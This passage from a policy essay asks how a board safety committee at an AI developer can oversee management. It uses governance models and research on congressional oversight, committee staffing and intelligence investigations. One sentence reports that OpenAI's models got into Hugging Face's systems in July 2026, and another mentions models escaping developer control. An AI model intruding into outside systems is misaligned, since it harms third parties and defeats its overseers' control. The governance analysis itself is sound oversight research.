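
Suppose the committee also has staff who find half of the problems that the briefing left out. They catch two of the remaining four. After two clean reports, the chance of a problem is 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%, so the committee can justify approval. It blocks eight releases in 100 and lets two bad ones through, at an expected cost of 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 30 = 0.68 per release. The staff have saved it 0.32 per release without any change in its formal power. With one release a year, staff costing $10 million a year would pay for themselves if blocking that release would cost more than about $31 million.

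The result depends on how good the briefing is and how large the harm is. In every row of this table, the staff find half of what the briefing missed, and the costs exclude staff pay.

| Case | Chance of a problem after a clean briefing | Blocking pays above | Lowest cost without staff | Lowest cost with staff | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original numbers | 4.3% | 3.3% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
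| Briefing reveals 80% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Briefing reveals 100% | 0% | 3.3% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| A released problem costs 10 | 4.3% | 10% | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| A released problem costs 100 | 4.3% | 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A briefing that reveals 80% of problems would help the committee as much as the original briefing plus staff. The committee needs its own staff less when management is candid and good at testing, and staff add nothing if the briefing already reveals every problem.

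Staff also add nothing when the harm from a released problem is set at 100. Even after two clean reports, the chance of a problem is 2.2%, more than twice what the committee can accept, so it still blocks every release. Staff would have to find more than about 77% of the problems the briefing missed before the committee could justify approving a release. With the original numbers, they would have to find more than about 22%. Staff who only reread management's test results could easily fall short of that, because they would tend to miss the same problems as the company's evaluators.

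Wrongly objecting to sound releases matters less here. With the original numbers, staff would still be worth having, leaving aside their pay, even if they objected to about a third of sound releases and the committee blocked all of those.

The example so far treats the quality of the briefing as fixed, but management can influence it, for instance by deciding which tests to run. Once briefings reveal about 69% of problems, a clean briefing is enough to win approval, so a management that only wanted approvals would have no reason to make them reveal more. The committee would then appear to be working, because it would approve about 93 releases in 100 and block the rest, but its expected loss would again be 1, the same as if it had blocked them all.

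### Would a tougher committee hear less?

A serious objection is that a board may learn less from its chief executive if it monitors him harder. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005), later published in the *Journal of Finance*, makes this argument about a board that advises the chief executive and sometimes overrules him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board also becomes better at interfering.

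Let U₀ be the uncertainty about the best project if the board can't give useful advice, and U₁ the uncertainty that remains if it can. Let k be what staying in control is worth to the chief executive, and let I be the board's independence, on a scale from 0 to 1. More independent boards monitor more. When k is greater than U₁, he shares his information only if

I ≤ (U₀ − U₁) / (U₁ × (k − U₁)).

The top of the fraction is what the chief executive gains from better advice, and the bottom reflects what he loses when a well-informed board interferes more often. He will share information with a board only up to a certain level of independence, and that level is lower the more he values control. Beyond it he tells the board nothing, so a slightly more independent board can be much less informed. Shareholders may then do better with a less independent one.

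Aghion and Tirole reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. In their model, a subordinate whose interests differ enough from his superior's is better off not helping her investigate.

Staff would make monitoring easier, so they should affect the chief executive's candour in much the same way as more independence would. The worked example gives a rough idea of how much candour the committee could lose before staff stopped being worth having. If the briefing originally revealed 60% of problems, staff are worth having unless that share falls below about 38%. If it originally revealed 80%, the break-even point is 60%. A committee with candid managers therefore has more to lose. Both figures assume that the staff still find half of what the briefing leaves out, which would be harder if they depended on the same managers for access.

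The objection is strongest when the chief executive values the board's advice, can choose what to tell it, and dislikes losing control. A committee that only monitors has little advice to offer, so he has less reason to be open with it. Adams and Ferreira also analyse this case, using the two-board systems found in countries such as Germany, and conclude that a separate monitoring board should be fully independent.

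Such a board still has an information problem. If the chief executive values control enough, he tells it nothing, and it can monitor properly only when it already knows what he knows. If there is an 80% chance that he alone has the relevant information, the board's expected monitoring is a fifth of the ideal level. For a committee in this position, the objection becomes an argument for staff, who give it a way to learn what the chief executive hasn't chosen to share.

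The SSC is only partly separate from the company's board. Three of its members also sit on that board, where they presumably advise Sam Altman as well as oversee him, and Kolter sees the board's papers. The separation Adams and Ferreira describe works only if the advising board doesn't pass what it hears to the overseeing one. At OpenAI, information can pass between the two, so a chief executive who was wary of the SSC might become more guarded with the company's board too. We can't tell from the theory how large this effect would be.

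A right to raw records would answer part of the objection. The committee would see test logs, monitoring alerts and lists of training runs as they stand in the company's systems, rather than a summary. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models like Crawford and Sobel's from those in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie. In the second kind of model, a manager with a good result will show it, so the committee can suspect the worst of a manager who shows nothing. That gives managers with middling results a reason to show theirs as well.

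Aghion and Tirole's model also suggests a good way for an uninformed committee to use its power to stop a release. In a variant where one of the projects would do harm, the superior can withhold approval until the subordinate produces hard evidence that the proposed project is not the harmful one. A safety committee could likewise refuse to consider a release until it had the full logs of every required test.

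But the committee can find a missing record suspicious only if it knows the record exists. Adams and Ferreira note that directors spend so little time in the firm that they may not know what information they need, which makes it hard to penalise a chief executive for withholding it. Someone who had run such tests would be much more likely to notice that one was missing.

Records also can't show the result of a test that nobody ran, or a doubt that an engineer mentioned only in conversation. Employees who expect the committee to read their messages may write less down, so some of the loss of candour that Adams and Ferreira describe would remain. A few part-time directors could not read all the logs of even one large training run, and if nobody else reads them for the committee, the chance of a hidden problem after a clean briefing is still 4.3%.

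## When does it work to wait for alarms instead of inspecting?

A committee that can't read all the logs could read none of them and wait for somebody to complain. The US Congress has the same choice with federal agencies, which make far more decisions than its members could examine. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about how much Congress can leave to complaints. Much of their analysis applies to a safety committee, but some of it depends on conditions that a secretive company lacks.

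### The case for waiting

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), McCubbins and Schwartz argued that scholars who thought Congress neglected its duty to oversee agencies were looking at only one kind of oversight. These scholars saw few formal investigations and little systematic checking. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of graduate students' notes, lists the scholars' explanations: policy had become too complex for legislators to follow, Congress wanted to keep politics out of the agencies, or Congress was too decentralised to oversee them properly.

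In police-patrol oversight, Congress itself examines a sample of what agencies do, to find and discourage violations of its wishes. It may read documents, commission studies, visit sites or hold hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules that help other people find problems and complain about them. The examples in Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture slides, include access to information and the right to challenge an agency's decisions in court.

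McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to prefer alarms to inspections because legislators want credit from voters and want to avoid blame. A legislator who spends a week inspecting an agency that turns out to be behaving well wins no votes for it. Inspections also cover only a sample of what an agency does, so they miss many violations, including some that hurt the legislator's own supporters. Those supporters will usually complain if they have a way to, and the people who complain gather most of the evidence.

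McCubbins and Schwartz thought alarms could serve the public better too. Laws often state their goals vaguely, so an inspector may not recognise a violation until someone affected by it objects. A complaint also shows who was harmed and by which decision, and an inspector who checks only a sample of an agency's work may never find this out.

Some of this carries over to a safety committee. Directors don't stand for election, but they are short of time and get little credit for an inspection that finds nothing. Safety frameworks can also be vague, and an engineer who objects to restarting a paused training run may show directors an ambiguity they hadn't noticed. But the argument for waiting for alarms is strongest for ordinary grievances, such as a refused licence, where the victim knows what happened and the overseer can put it right later. Missing one case in ten is tolerable there, but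 much less so if the missed case could kill thousands of people.

The political scientist Rachel Potter, also cited in Magazinnik's slides, objects that agencies respond to the procedures Congress imposes and can turn them to their advantage. A developer that writes its own rules for raising concerns has the same opportunity.

### When can an overseer believe an alarm?

McCubbins returned to the subject ten years later with Arthur Lupia in *Learning from Oversight* (1994). They wanted to derive the conditions under which legislators can cope with agencies' greater expertise. Earlier scholars had assumed either that legislators could or that they couldn't. Their companion article, *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (1994), sets out a version of Lupia and McCubbins's model in full.

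An agency proposes a new policy, but the legislature doesn't know what the policy would do. An informed source tells the legislature that the proposal is better or worse than the current policy, but the source may lie. With probability v, the legislature then learns the truth from somebody else, and a source who lied suffers a penalty t. The legislature can also pay to inspect the proposal before accepting or refusing it.

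The source of an alarm can be an outsider or the agency itself. In this model, a management briefing to a safety committee would therefore count as a fire alarm, and the committee would have the same reasons to believe or doubt the briefing as it would a complaint.

Lupia and McCubbins find four things that help the legislature learn from a source:

- The source probably wants the same outcome as the legislature.
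- The source expects to pay for lying.
- Somebody who knows the facts has taken a visible and costly action.
- Somebody else may verify the message.

Except in extreme cases, no single one of the four conditions is necessary or sufficient for alarms to work. If all four are missing and inspection costs too much, the legislature learns nothing, and delegating a decision means giving up control of it.

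In the article's numerical example, policies lie on a scale from 0 to 1. The legislature wants 0.5, the current policy is 0.2, and the agency wants 0.1 and proposes it. The legislature would do better to refuse, but it knows only that the proposal could be anywhere on the scale. The source secretly agrees with the agency, though the legislature thinks there is an 80% chance that the source is on its side.

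| What the legislature has | How far from 0.5 it expects the proposal to be | Decision | How far from 0.5 it ends up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No source | 0.25 | Accepts | 0.4 |
| The source, with no penalty for lying | 0.17, after hearing "better" | Accepts | 0.4 |
| The source, with an expected penalty of 0.1 | 0.35, after hearing "worse" | Refuses | 0.3 |

Adding a source that the legislature mostly trusts makes the legislature more confident without making it any less wrong. The penalty for lying solves the problem because the source would gain only 0.1 from the lie, which is the distance between the policy it wants and the current one. Once the penalty equals that gain, the source tells the truth.

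The expected penalty, t × v, depends on both the punishment and the chance of a check. If a source would lose 0.5 when caught, a one-in-five chance of a check is enough to keep it honest in this example. If the chance is one in twenty, the loss has to be 2, which is more than anything at stake on a scale from 0 to 1. If nobody ever checks, no penalty is large enough. Staff who verified a fifth of what management told a committee could make the rest more truthful too, provided managers knew the truth and lying had consequences.

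In this model, however, a source has to say either "better" or "worse". A safety committee would hear nothing most of the time, and that silence could mean that nothing is wrong, that nobody noticed a problem, or that nobody dared to report one.

People also tend to complain only about mistakes that hurt them. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) describes work by the economist Canice Prendergast on agencies that hand out benefits. Applicants complain when an agency wrongly refuses them but not when it wrongly approves them, just as students complain only about grades that are too low. Similarly, AI customers probably complain when a model refuses a harmless request but not when it helps them with a weapon. A developer guided mainly by customer complaints would therefore tend to loosen its safeguards.

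Too many alarms can also be a problem. In the US courts of appeals, a dissenting judge can alert the Supreme Court that colleagues have departed from its doctrine. Cameron and Gordon report an analysis by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, who found that a judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the Supreme Court stops paying attention. A safety committee might likewise stop paying attention to an employee who objected to every release, even if one objection was correct and important.

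Cameron and Gordon study elections, where a challenger has a strong reason to expose an incumbent's failures. They conclude that a challenger's alarms can be very informative, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss them as fake. Almost nobody outside the company can check accusations about an unreleased model.

### What Congress does in practice

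*Keeping a Watchful Eye* (Aberbach, 1991) found that active inspection by legislative committees had grown sharply since the early 1970s, which suggests that legislators did not strongly prefer to wait for alarms. Committees were spending more of their time on hearings about agencies' work, and their staff were busy collecting information on how programmes ran. Aberbach tracked committee activity back to 1961, interviewed members and senior staff, and analysed committee reports, according to the Wilson Center's *Overseeing Oversight*. In the decade after the book, committees met less often but gave almost a third of their meetings to oversight, a higher share than in earlier decades.

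A committee may hold a hearing because somebody complained, so a rise in hearings doesn't show that committees are inspecting more. In 2013, Steven Balla and Christopher Deering sorted hearings into patrols, which committees start on their own, and alarms, which respond to complaints. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) cite their study, along with Aberbach's, as evidence that committees put considerable resources into monitoring agencies, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Congress mostly waits for complaints.

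More recently, however, MacDonald (2023) examined more than 2,700 hearings that the House Energy and Commerce Committee held between 1969 and 2018, and found that oversight had declined. The study covers only one committee, although an important one with a wide remit. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* describes Elaine Kamarck's broader argument that Congress still responds to scandals but has become less willing to look for problems on its own initiative. She proposes a new office to give Congress early warning.

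Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) finds that Congress oversees agencies more often, and in more ways, than earlier studies suggested, because most of those studies counted only one form of oversight, usually hearings. A letter from a committee's staff to an agency may not be counted at all, and it could be either a routine check or a response to an alarm.

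Congress clearly uses both inspections and alarms, and the mix has changed over time. The 1984 article seems right that Congress relies heavily on complaints, but wrong if it implies that legislators can do without inspection. None of these counts measures how many problems each method caught. Even if every legislator preferred alarms, what suits legislators wouldn't necessarily suit a committee trying to prevent a disaster.

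### Who could raise an alarm about an unreleased model?

An alarm system needs people who can see a problem and care about it. Lupia and McCubbins mention a 1977 US law that makes strip-mining companies submit plans for protecting nearby land and water. A farmer downstream can see when the water goes bad and has an obvious reason to object. An unreleased model has no customers and usually affects no one outside the company. Hugging Face was an exception in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got into its systems, but at best it could have seen the intrusion, not the training run behind it.

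That leaves employees as the main source of alarms. Those who own shares in the company may lose money if they delay a release, so they don't entirely share the committee's interests.

The employees then have to reach the committee. Anyone can write to a member of Congress, and many US laws give people the right to challenge an agency in court. An engineer at a frontier developer, however, has to keep the company's secrets and has far fewer people to tell. If employees can reach the directors only through management, managers decide whether the directors hear about a problem.

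An engineer who complains about a developer usually works for it, unlike an environmental group that complains about an agency. Without protection, many employees will keep quiet. But protection also removes one reason to believe an alarm, since directors have good reason to take a report seriously when an engineer has risked a career to make it. Once reporting is safe and easy, directors will hear about more real problems, but also more misunderstandings and personal grudges. Protection is still worth having, because the committee can't respond to alarms that nobody raises, but it makes the committee rely more on its own ability to check what employees report.

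Competition between sources also helps Congress check what it is told. Lobbyists want to keep their access to legislators, so they have a reason to be accurate, especially when a rival group is eager to expose a mistake. A developer working in secret has few such rivals. Its competitors don't know enough to dispute its claims, and although its safety researchers and product managers may disagree, they work under the same chief executive.

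Alarms have to come early enough to act on, and this is the condition AI meets least well. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes fire-alarm oversight as what Congress does when something has gone really wrong, usually after it has made the news. That can be soon enough for a bad regulation, which Congress can change, but it may be far too late once a model has helped somebody make a weapon or escaped the developer's control. To raise an alarm before release, somebody has to recognise a danger before it causes harm, which is harder to do and much harder to prove.

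Automated monitors can detect problems faster than people, as OpenAI's did in September. But they are built to detect the problems their designers anticipated, so they give a board committee little information about flaws in the company's judgment.

An alarm works only if all five conditions hold. Suppose there is an 80% chance of each: that somebody sees a serious problem, is willing to report it, reaches the committee, is believed, and is in time. If the five are independent, the committee hears in time about 0.8⁵, or 33%, of serious problems. If one release in ten has a serious problem, hearing nothing lowers the chance that a release has one only from 10% to about 7%. In the earlier worked example, the committee could justify a release only if that chance was below 3.3%. To reach that threshold through alarms alone, each condition would have to hold about 93% of the time. Real failures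 are probably correlated, since a company that punishes complaints may also make directors hard to reach. In that case, the committee would hear in time about somewhat more than 33% of serious problems.

### What alarms leave for staff to do

We can also use the numbers in Lupia and McCubbins' example to see how far alarms replace inspection. Suppose the legislature can pay to learn exactly what the agency has proposed. This table shows the most it should pay if there is no penalty for lying.

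| What the legislature has heard | Most it should pay to inspect |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, because it has no source | 0.040 |
| "Better", from a source it trusts 80% | 0.008 |
| "Worse", from the same source | 0.038 |

A reassuring message from the source makes inspection much less useful, but a warning barely changes its value, because the source might have a reason to block a good proposal. Averaged over both messages, the ability to inspect is worth 0.022 with a source and 0.040 without one, so having a source removes a bit less than half of the value of inspection.

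Alarms therefore avoid most of the inspections that would have found nothing, but somebody still has to investigate when one rings. Hall and Miler (2008) similarly argue that good procedures reduce the need for members of Congress to step in but don't eliminate it, and that the procedures sometimes work only because a member does. Congress also created its own office to check on agencies, now called the Government Accountability Office, which audits them and investigates when members ask.

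According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight* (2010), an investigation needs, among other things, a committed chair, members willing to spend weeks or months on the work, an experienced professional staff with investigative skills, thorough preparation, and follow-through on recommendations. If the administration doesn't cooperate, the committee may have to compel it to hand over documents.

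An engineer might tell Kolter, the SSC's chair, that evaluators stopped trying to draw out a dangerous capability two weeks early. Someone would then have to find out what the original plan was, read the test logs, interview the evaluators separately, and decide whether the lost two weeks matter, all without revealing who complained. Kolter or Paul Christiano could do this once or twice. With a dozen complaints a year, some of them mistaken, part-time directors would have to ignore most of them or pass them to management. Passing them on would put the people under suspicion in charge of the investigation, and employees who noticed this would have less reason to raise the next alarm.

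Waiting for alarms also works only if the committee wants to hear them. *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (Reynolds and Maehr, 2023) notes that congressional committees tend to give less attention to the executive branch when the president's party controls Congress. Three members of OpenAI's committee may be similarly reluctant, because they sit on the company's board and an alarm might concern a decision they helped make. Staff can't remove that reluctance, but an investigator's written finding is harder to ignore than an unverified complaint.

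Alarms are most useful against skipped tests, broken safeguards and breaches of the safety framework, because somebody inside the company knows about those. They are least useful against a capability that every test missed, which the company can find in advance only by searching for it. To judge whether the company has searched hard enough, a committee needs somebody who can repeat part of the search.

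## What does research on Congress show about staff?

Congressional committees have had their own professional staff since the 1940s, and staff numbers have varied enough for researchers to look for effects. The committees that oversee intelligence agencies are an especially useful comparison for a safety committee, because the agencies' work is about as secret as an unreleased model.

### What committee staff do

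Before a hearing, committee staff read the documents an agency hands over, interview its officials and write questions for members to ask. Afterwards they compare the answers with the documents, and months later they check whether the agency did what it promised. When an official describes a programme, staff may also remember that the agency described it differently three years earlier.

Some of this work never leads to a hearing. In one inquiry that Selin describes, committee staff read a group's posts and emails, reviewed reports by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, and used information from Congress's support agencies. The committee then published a written report.

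On most congressional committees, the chair and the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) hire separate staffs, which don't always share what they find, according to *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023), an article from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University.

Before 1946, congressional committees typically borrowed experts from the agencies they oversaw, according to Bolton and Thrower's *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2015). Only two committees had staff who were regarded as experts and tended to stay. A 1946 law gave each committee up to four professional staff, and the total number of committee staff nearly doubled by 1950. The committee behind the law complained that Congress had long lacked the means to inspect agencies' work continuously.

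Congress borrowed experts from agencies for decades before it decided to pay for its own staff, though this history doesn't prove that the borrowed experts protected their agencies. OpenAI's memorandum with California allows a similar arrangement, since the Foundation can borrow the company's employees.

### How many staff committees have

The House appears to keep no official total of its staff, so Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted the names in its telephone directories. Petersen and Wolanin (2023), in *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*, did the same for the Senate. Both reports come from the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members and committees.

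| Year | House committee staff | Senate committee staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | 1,891 | 1,084 |
| 1992 | 2,233 | 1,216 |
| 1994 | 1,947 | 1,094 |
| 1995 | 1,258 | 915 |
| 2010 | 1,508 | 1,246 |
| 2022 | 1,178 | 1,194 |
| 2023 | 1,170 | No count |

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and cut committee staff when they took over. House committees lost 35% of their staff in a year and Senate committees lost 16%. Senate committee staffing has since recovered, but House committees had 38% fewer staff in 2023 than in 1977.

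Directories can miss people or list them after they have left. Payroll counts in Brookings' *Chapter 5* (2019), the staffing chapter of *Vital Statistics on Congress*, show an even larger fall in 1995, of 39% in the House and 24% in the Senate. These counts are less useful for recent years because the committee figures still stop at 2015 in the April 2026 edition (Reynolds and Ward, 2026).

The support agencies shrank too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) went from 4,958 staff in 1993 to 2,989 in 2015. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. OTA's 143 staff had explained science and technology to members of both parties. For example, while Congress was debating clean air law, they modelled the effects of different provisions.

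Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella of the Brennan Center report in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023) that the House science committee lost nearly 45% of its staff between 1994 and 2016, and that only about 2% of all congressional staff have PhDs. But Congress has rebuilt some of what it lost. The science and technology group at the Government Accountability Office grew from 49 people in 2019 to 157 in August 2023, which is more than the Office of Technology Assessment had.

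### Do more staff restrain the executive?

Bolton and Thrower's paper is the most direct attempt to find out whether staff help Congress constrain the president. They studied executive orders, which are instructions from the president to federal agencies that generally have the force of law. Under divided government, when the opposing party controls at least one chamber of Congress, a president has more reason to bypass Congress and Congress has more reason to resist. They argued that the outcome depends on how capable Congress is. If it has few staff, it writes vague laws and can't follow up, so the president fills the gaps. With more staff, it can write detailed laws and check how agencies carry them out.

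Researchers counted the executive orders issued each year from 1905 to 2013, leaving out ceremonial ones, and adjusted for war, inflation, federal spending and differences between presidents. From 1905 to 1944, presidents issued 55% more orders in years of divided government than in years of unified government. From 1945 to 2013, they issued 10% fewer in years of divided government.

They then dropped the 1945 dividing line and tested staffing directly. If S is the number of committee staff in both chambers together, their estimates imply that divided government multiplies the number of executive orders by

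exp(1.68 − 0.24 × ln S).

Each doubling of staff lowers this multiplier by about 15%. Putting in staffing levels from the payroll counts gives the following.

| Committee staff | When Congress had about that many | Executive orders under divided government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1914 | 36% more |
| 1,100 | Mid-1960s | No difference |
| 3,200 | 1991 | 23% fewer |
| 2,000 | 2015 | 13% fewer |

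On these estimates, the 1995 cuts weakened Congress's ability to constrain presidents but did not eliminate it. Consistent with this, Bolton and Thrower also found that presidents still issued fewer executive orders under divided government between 1995 and 2013.

The evidence is weaker than the formula suggests. Staff counts before 1970 exist only for scattered years, and Bolton and Thrower estimated the missing years by assuming steady change between the known counts. Only six years between 1905 and 1944 had divided government, although finer measures of disagreement between president and Congress gave similar results. If the line between the earlier and later periods is moved by one year, to 1946, the later effect is not statistically significant.

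The timing also fits poorly, because Congress didn't reach 1,100 committee staff until about twenty years after presidents' behaviour is supposed to have changed. The published estimates are rounded, so the figure could be anywhere from about 930 to 1,300, which moves the date by a few years either way. Staff were probably only part of what changed. In 1935 Congress required the government to publish executive orders, and in 1946 it made agencies give notice before many major decisions. The study therefore shows a correlation and offers a plausible mechanism, but it can't separate the effect of staff from the effects of everything else Congress gained.

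The study is also hard to apply to a safety committee because it doesn't measure how often staff discover something hidden. Executive orders have been public since 1935, so the study measures only how far Congress restrains conduct it can see. And the formula can't describe a committee with no staff, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Information is also of limited use to a legislature that can't act on it. Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019), in *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems*, argue that executives are freer to act alone when the parties are far apart and majorities are thin, because the legislature then struggles to retaliate. The SSC is better placed because it can halt a release without getting a bill through two chambers.

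Research on hearings bears more directly on oversight. Reynolds and Maehr summarise work showing that a chamber holds more hearings when the president is from the other party, but that this difference disappears in committees with few staff. When a committee has few staff, wanting to investigate makes little difference to how many hearings it holds. This is again a correlation, and a chair who cares about oversight may hire more staff in the first place.

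Clarke explains in LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* that the effect of staffing on lawmakers is hard to establish because Congress usually changes staffing for a whole chamber at once, which leaves researchers no comparison group. An exception came in 1995, when the House abolished its legislative service organisations, groups of members who pooled money to employ shared staff. The leaders of these groups lost staff while other members didn't. Clarke compared them and found that losing staff made the leaders less effective lawmakers.

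Clarke's study is the most likely of these to have identified a cause. But many of the leaders were Democrats who lost their majority in the same year, which would have made them less effective anyway, so a good comparison has to account for that. Passing bills is also a different job from finding out what an agency is hiding.

### Where committees get information instead

In a 2016 survey that Kornberg and Kinsella cite, 81% of senior congressional staff called access to nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24% were very satisfied with their access. Lobbyists fill some of the gap. They tend to know committee staff already, they suggest witnesses who suit their clients, and they find inexperienced staff easier to manipulate.

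For *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You compiled the best data on whom committees listen to, covering 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that some kinds of witness provide much more analysis than others, and that partisan considerations affect how much committees rely on outsiders and which ones they choose. These findings concern the choice of witnesses, so they don't show that a committee with more staff would have learned more.

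Reynolds and Maehr found a similar pattern in House hearings on the executive branch. Federal agencies supplied 43% of the witnesses in 2019 and 2020, when Democrats ran the House and Donald Trump was president. They supplied 51% in 2021 and 2022, when Democrats held both the House and the presidency. The share was lower under Trump partly because several of his officials refused to appear.

Kornberg and Kinsella use a border project to show what can go wrong. Between 2005 and 2011, the government spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors, radars and cameras. Boeing built the system, but it never worked properly. Evidence of technical problems had emerged by 2007, but Congress apparently relied on the company's assurance that the technology was proven.

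That account may be a little unfair to Congress. GAO auditors told two House subcommittees in October 2007 that software problems had delayed the first section, yet the project ran until 2011. Congress lacked expertise, but its members also kept funding the project after being warned. More staff would have helped mainly with the lack of expertise.

### When motive matters more

The clearest sign that staff aren't enough is that House committees did less oversight after the president's party changed, even though their staff numbers stayed nearly the same. According to Reynolds and Maehr, the committees sent roughly three times as many letters overseeing the executive branch in 2019 and 2020 as in 2021 and 2022. They also held 405 oversight hearings in the earlier period and 323 in the later one. By Petersen's count, the committees averaged about 1,260 staff in the earlier period and 1,250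 in the later one.

The pandemic exaggerates the contrast, because committees that couldn't meet in 2020 wrote letters instead. But the share of committee letters about executive oversight also fell, from 63% to 32%, and it is hard to see how staffing could explain that.

The House and Senate intelligence committees both investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. The House committee's staff grew from 26 in 2016 to 35 in 2018. But its investigation split along party lines and each side prepared its own report, as Brookings' *The cautionary tale of the House Intelligence Committee's recent failures* recounts. The Senate committee, which had 39 staff in 2017, produced findings that most members of both parties accepted. The committees had similar numbers of staff, so the outcomes probably differed because their leaders wanted different things.

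However, the political scientist Paul Light concluded in a 2016 paper for Brookings that other factors mattered more than divided government in causing bad investigations, and that an investigation under divided government could still have a lasting impact. He had examined 100 major investigations of failures in the executive branch between 1945 and 2012. POGO's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations*, guidance from a group that campaigns for better oversight, gives three reasons why investigations fail: partisanship, stonewalling by the executive branch, and too few experienced investigators, of which hiring would fix only the last.

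Motive also affects staff numbers. In *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices* (2021), Crosson, Furnas and colleagues analysed 236,000 quarterly payroll records covering 120,000 people who worked in House members' offices between 1993 and 2014. They found that members of both parties had shifted resources from legislative work to representing their districts, to a similar degree. Individual members shifted more over time, and new members shifted more than the people they replaced.

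Crosson and colleagues attribute the change to competition for control of the House and to party leaders taking over lawmaking. The records make a strong case that the decline happened. They say less about why, and they cover members' own offices, not committees. (The move towards district offices may also have stopped. Furnas and LaPira, in *Congressional Brain Drain*, put the share of members' staff who work in Washington at about half in recent years, down from over 70% in the 1970s. Petersen's figures show a smaller fall, from 64% in 1977 to 56% in 2023, with the low point around 2004.)

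If members of Congress can let their expertise decline because other things win more votes, directors could do the same. An SSC may lack staff because the board doesn't much want them, in which case any staff it was required to hire could be ignored.

Staff can also pursue their own goals. In *Unelected Representatives* (1980), written just after committee staffs had roughly tripled, the political scientist Michael Malbin argued that ambitious staff made their names by starting new bills and hearings. This added to members' workload, and members increasingly negotiated with one another through their staff. Malbin had worked around Congress and knew it well, but the book relies on interviews and case studies, so it shows that this happened but not how often.

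A safety committee could easily have a version of this problem. An analyst who wants to be noticed has a reason to find something wrong with every release, and a director with five hours a week for the committee may end up repeating the analyst's views. The committee's staff would then hold the real authority instead of management. That is still an improvement if the staff share the committee's goals, but the directors would have to check whether they do.

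### A senator without staff

On 17 July 2003, officials briefed a few members of Congress on a secret National Security Agency programme that collected communications without the usual warrants. One of them was Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. The rules of the briefing barred him from discussing it with anyone else, including the committee's staff, who had security clearances.

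Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day, pointing out that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer. Because he couldn't consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices, and released it in December 2005, after the *New York Times* had revealed the programme. He said then that nobody had addressed his concerns.

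Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, replied that senators have plenty of ways to put pressure on the executive branch and that Rockefeller had been feigning helplessness. Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have kept writing, demanded another briefing or tried to block funding. But each of these would have been easier to justify if Rockefeller had known what was wrong with the programme, and he had no way to find out.

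For the surveillance programme's first year and a half, only one lawyer in the Justice Department office that judged its legality had access to it. After he left in 2003, two other lawyers were able to study the details and found serious factual and legal flaws in his work. By March 2004 the department's leaders were refusing to approve the programme as it stood, and several were ready to resign. President Bush then changed it.

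The two lawyers had time, access and the right training, and needed less than a year. They worked for the executive branch, so the case shows that expert scrutiny can come from inside an organisation. Rockefeller had been given the same basic facts and sat on the committee that was supposed to check them, but he could not make use of the facts or his seat.

### A small staff and six million pages

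The same Senate committee later carried out one of the largest investigations in its history. In December 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The agency offered the committee its written cables instead, and two staff members spent about a year reading them, often at night and at weekends. They found that the interrogations had been far harsher than the CIA had told the committee. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to examine the whole interrogation programme.

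Daniel Jones, a former FBI analyst, led a core team of fewer than ten people. The CIA made them work in one of its buildings in Virginia and hired contractors to read every document before the team could see it. The CIA said the study cost more than $40 million, and this screening accounted for much of the cost. The team eventually received over six million pages, without an index.

They couldn't have read them all. Five people working full time from March 2009 to December 2012 would each have had to read nearly 1,400 pages every working day. They used a search tool instead, so what they found depended on knowing what to look for.

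They ran into other obstacles:

- Republican members withdrew their staff from the study in 2009, after the attorney general opened a criminal inquiry into some of the interrogations.
- Because of the same inquiry, CIA employees wouldn't give interviews, and the team had to use records of interviews by the CIA's inspector general.
- In 2010 the CIA twice removed documents that it had already handed over, about 920 documents or parts of documents in all.
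- The White House withheld more than 9,000 others.
- CIA employees later searched computers that the agency had set aside for the committee. The agency's director, John Brennan, denied wrongdoing at first and apologised in July 2014, after the inspector general had confirmed it.

The committee approved a report of more than 6,700 pages in December 2012, by 9 votes to 6, and published a summary of about 500 pages two years later. The CIA had told overseers that it had held fewer than 100 detainees, but the staff counted 119 and concluded that at least 26 of them didn't meet the agency's own standard for detention. They also compared the CIA's records with 20 of its most frequent examples of harsh interrogation producing valuable intelligence, and judged all 20 examples wrong in fundamental respects.

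The CIA accepted that it had managed the programme badly, but disputed that it had systematically misled people or learned nothing useful. Republican members objected that the staff had reached conclusions about officials without interviewing them. This is a fair criticism of the study's judgments about what officials intended, but it matters much less for the study's count of detainees or its checks of claims about particular plots against cables from the time.

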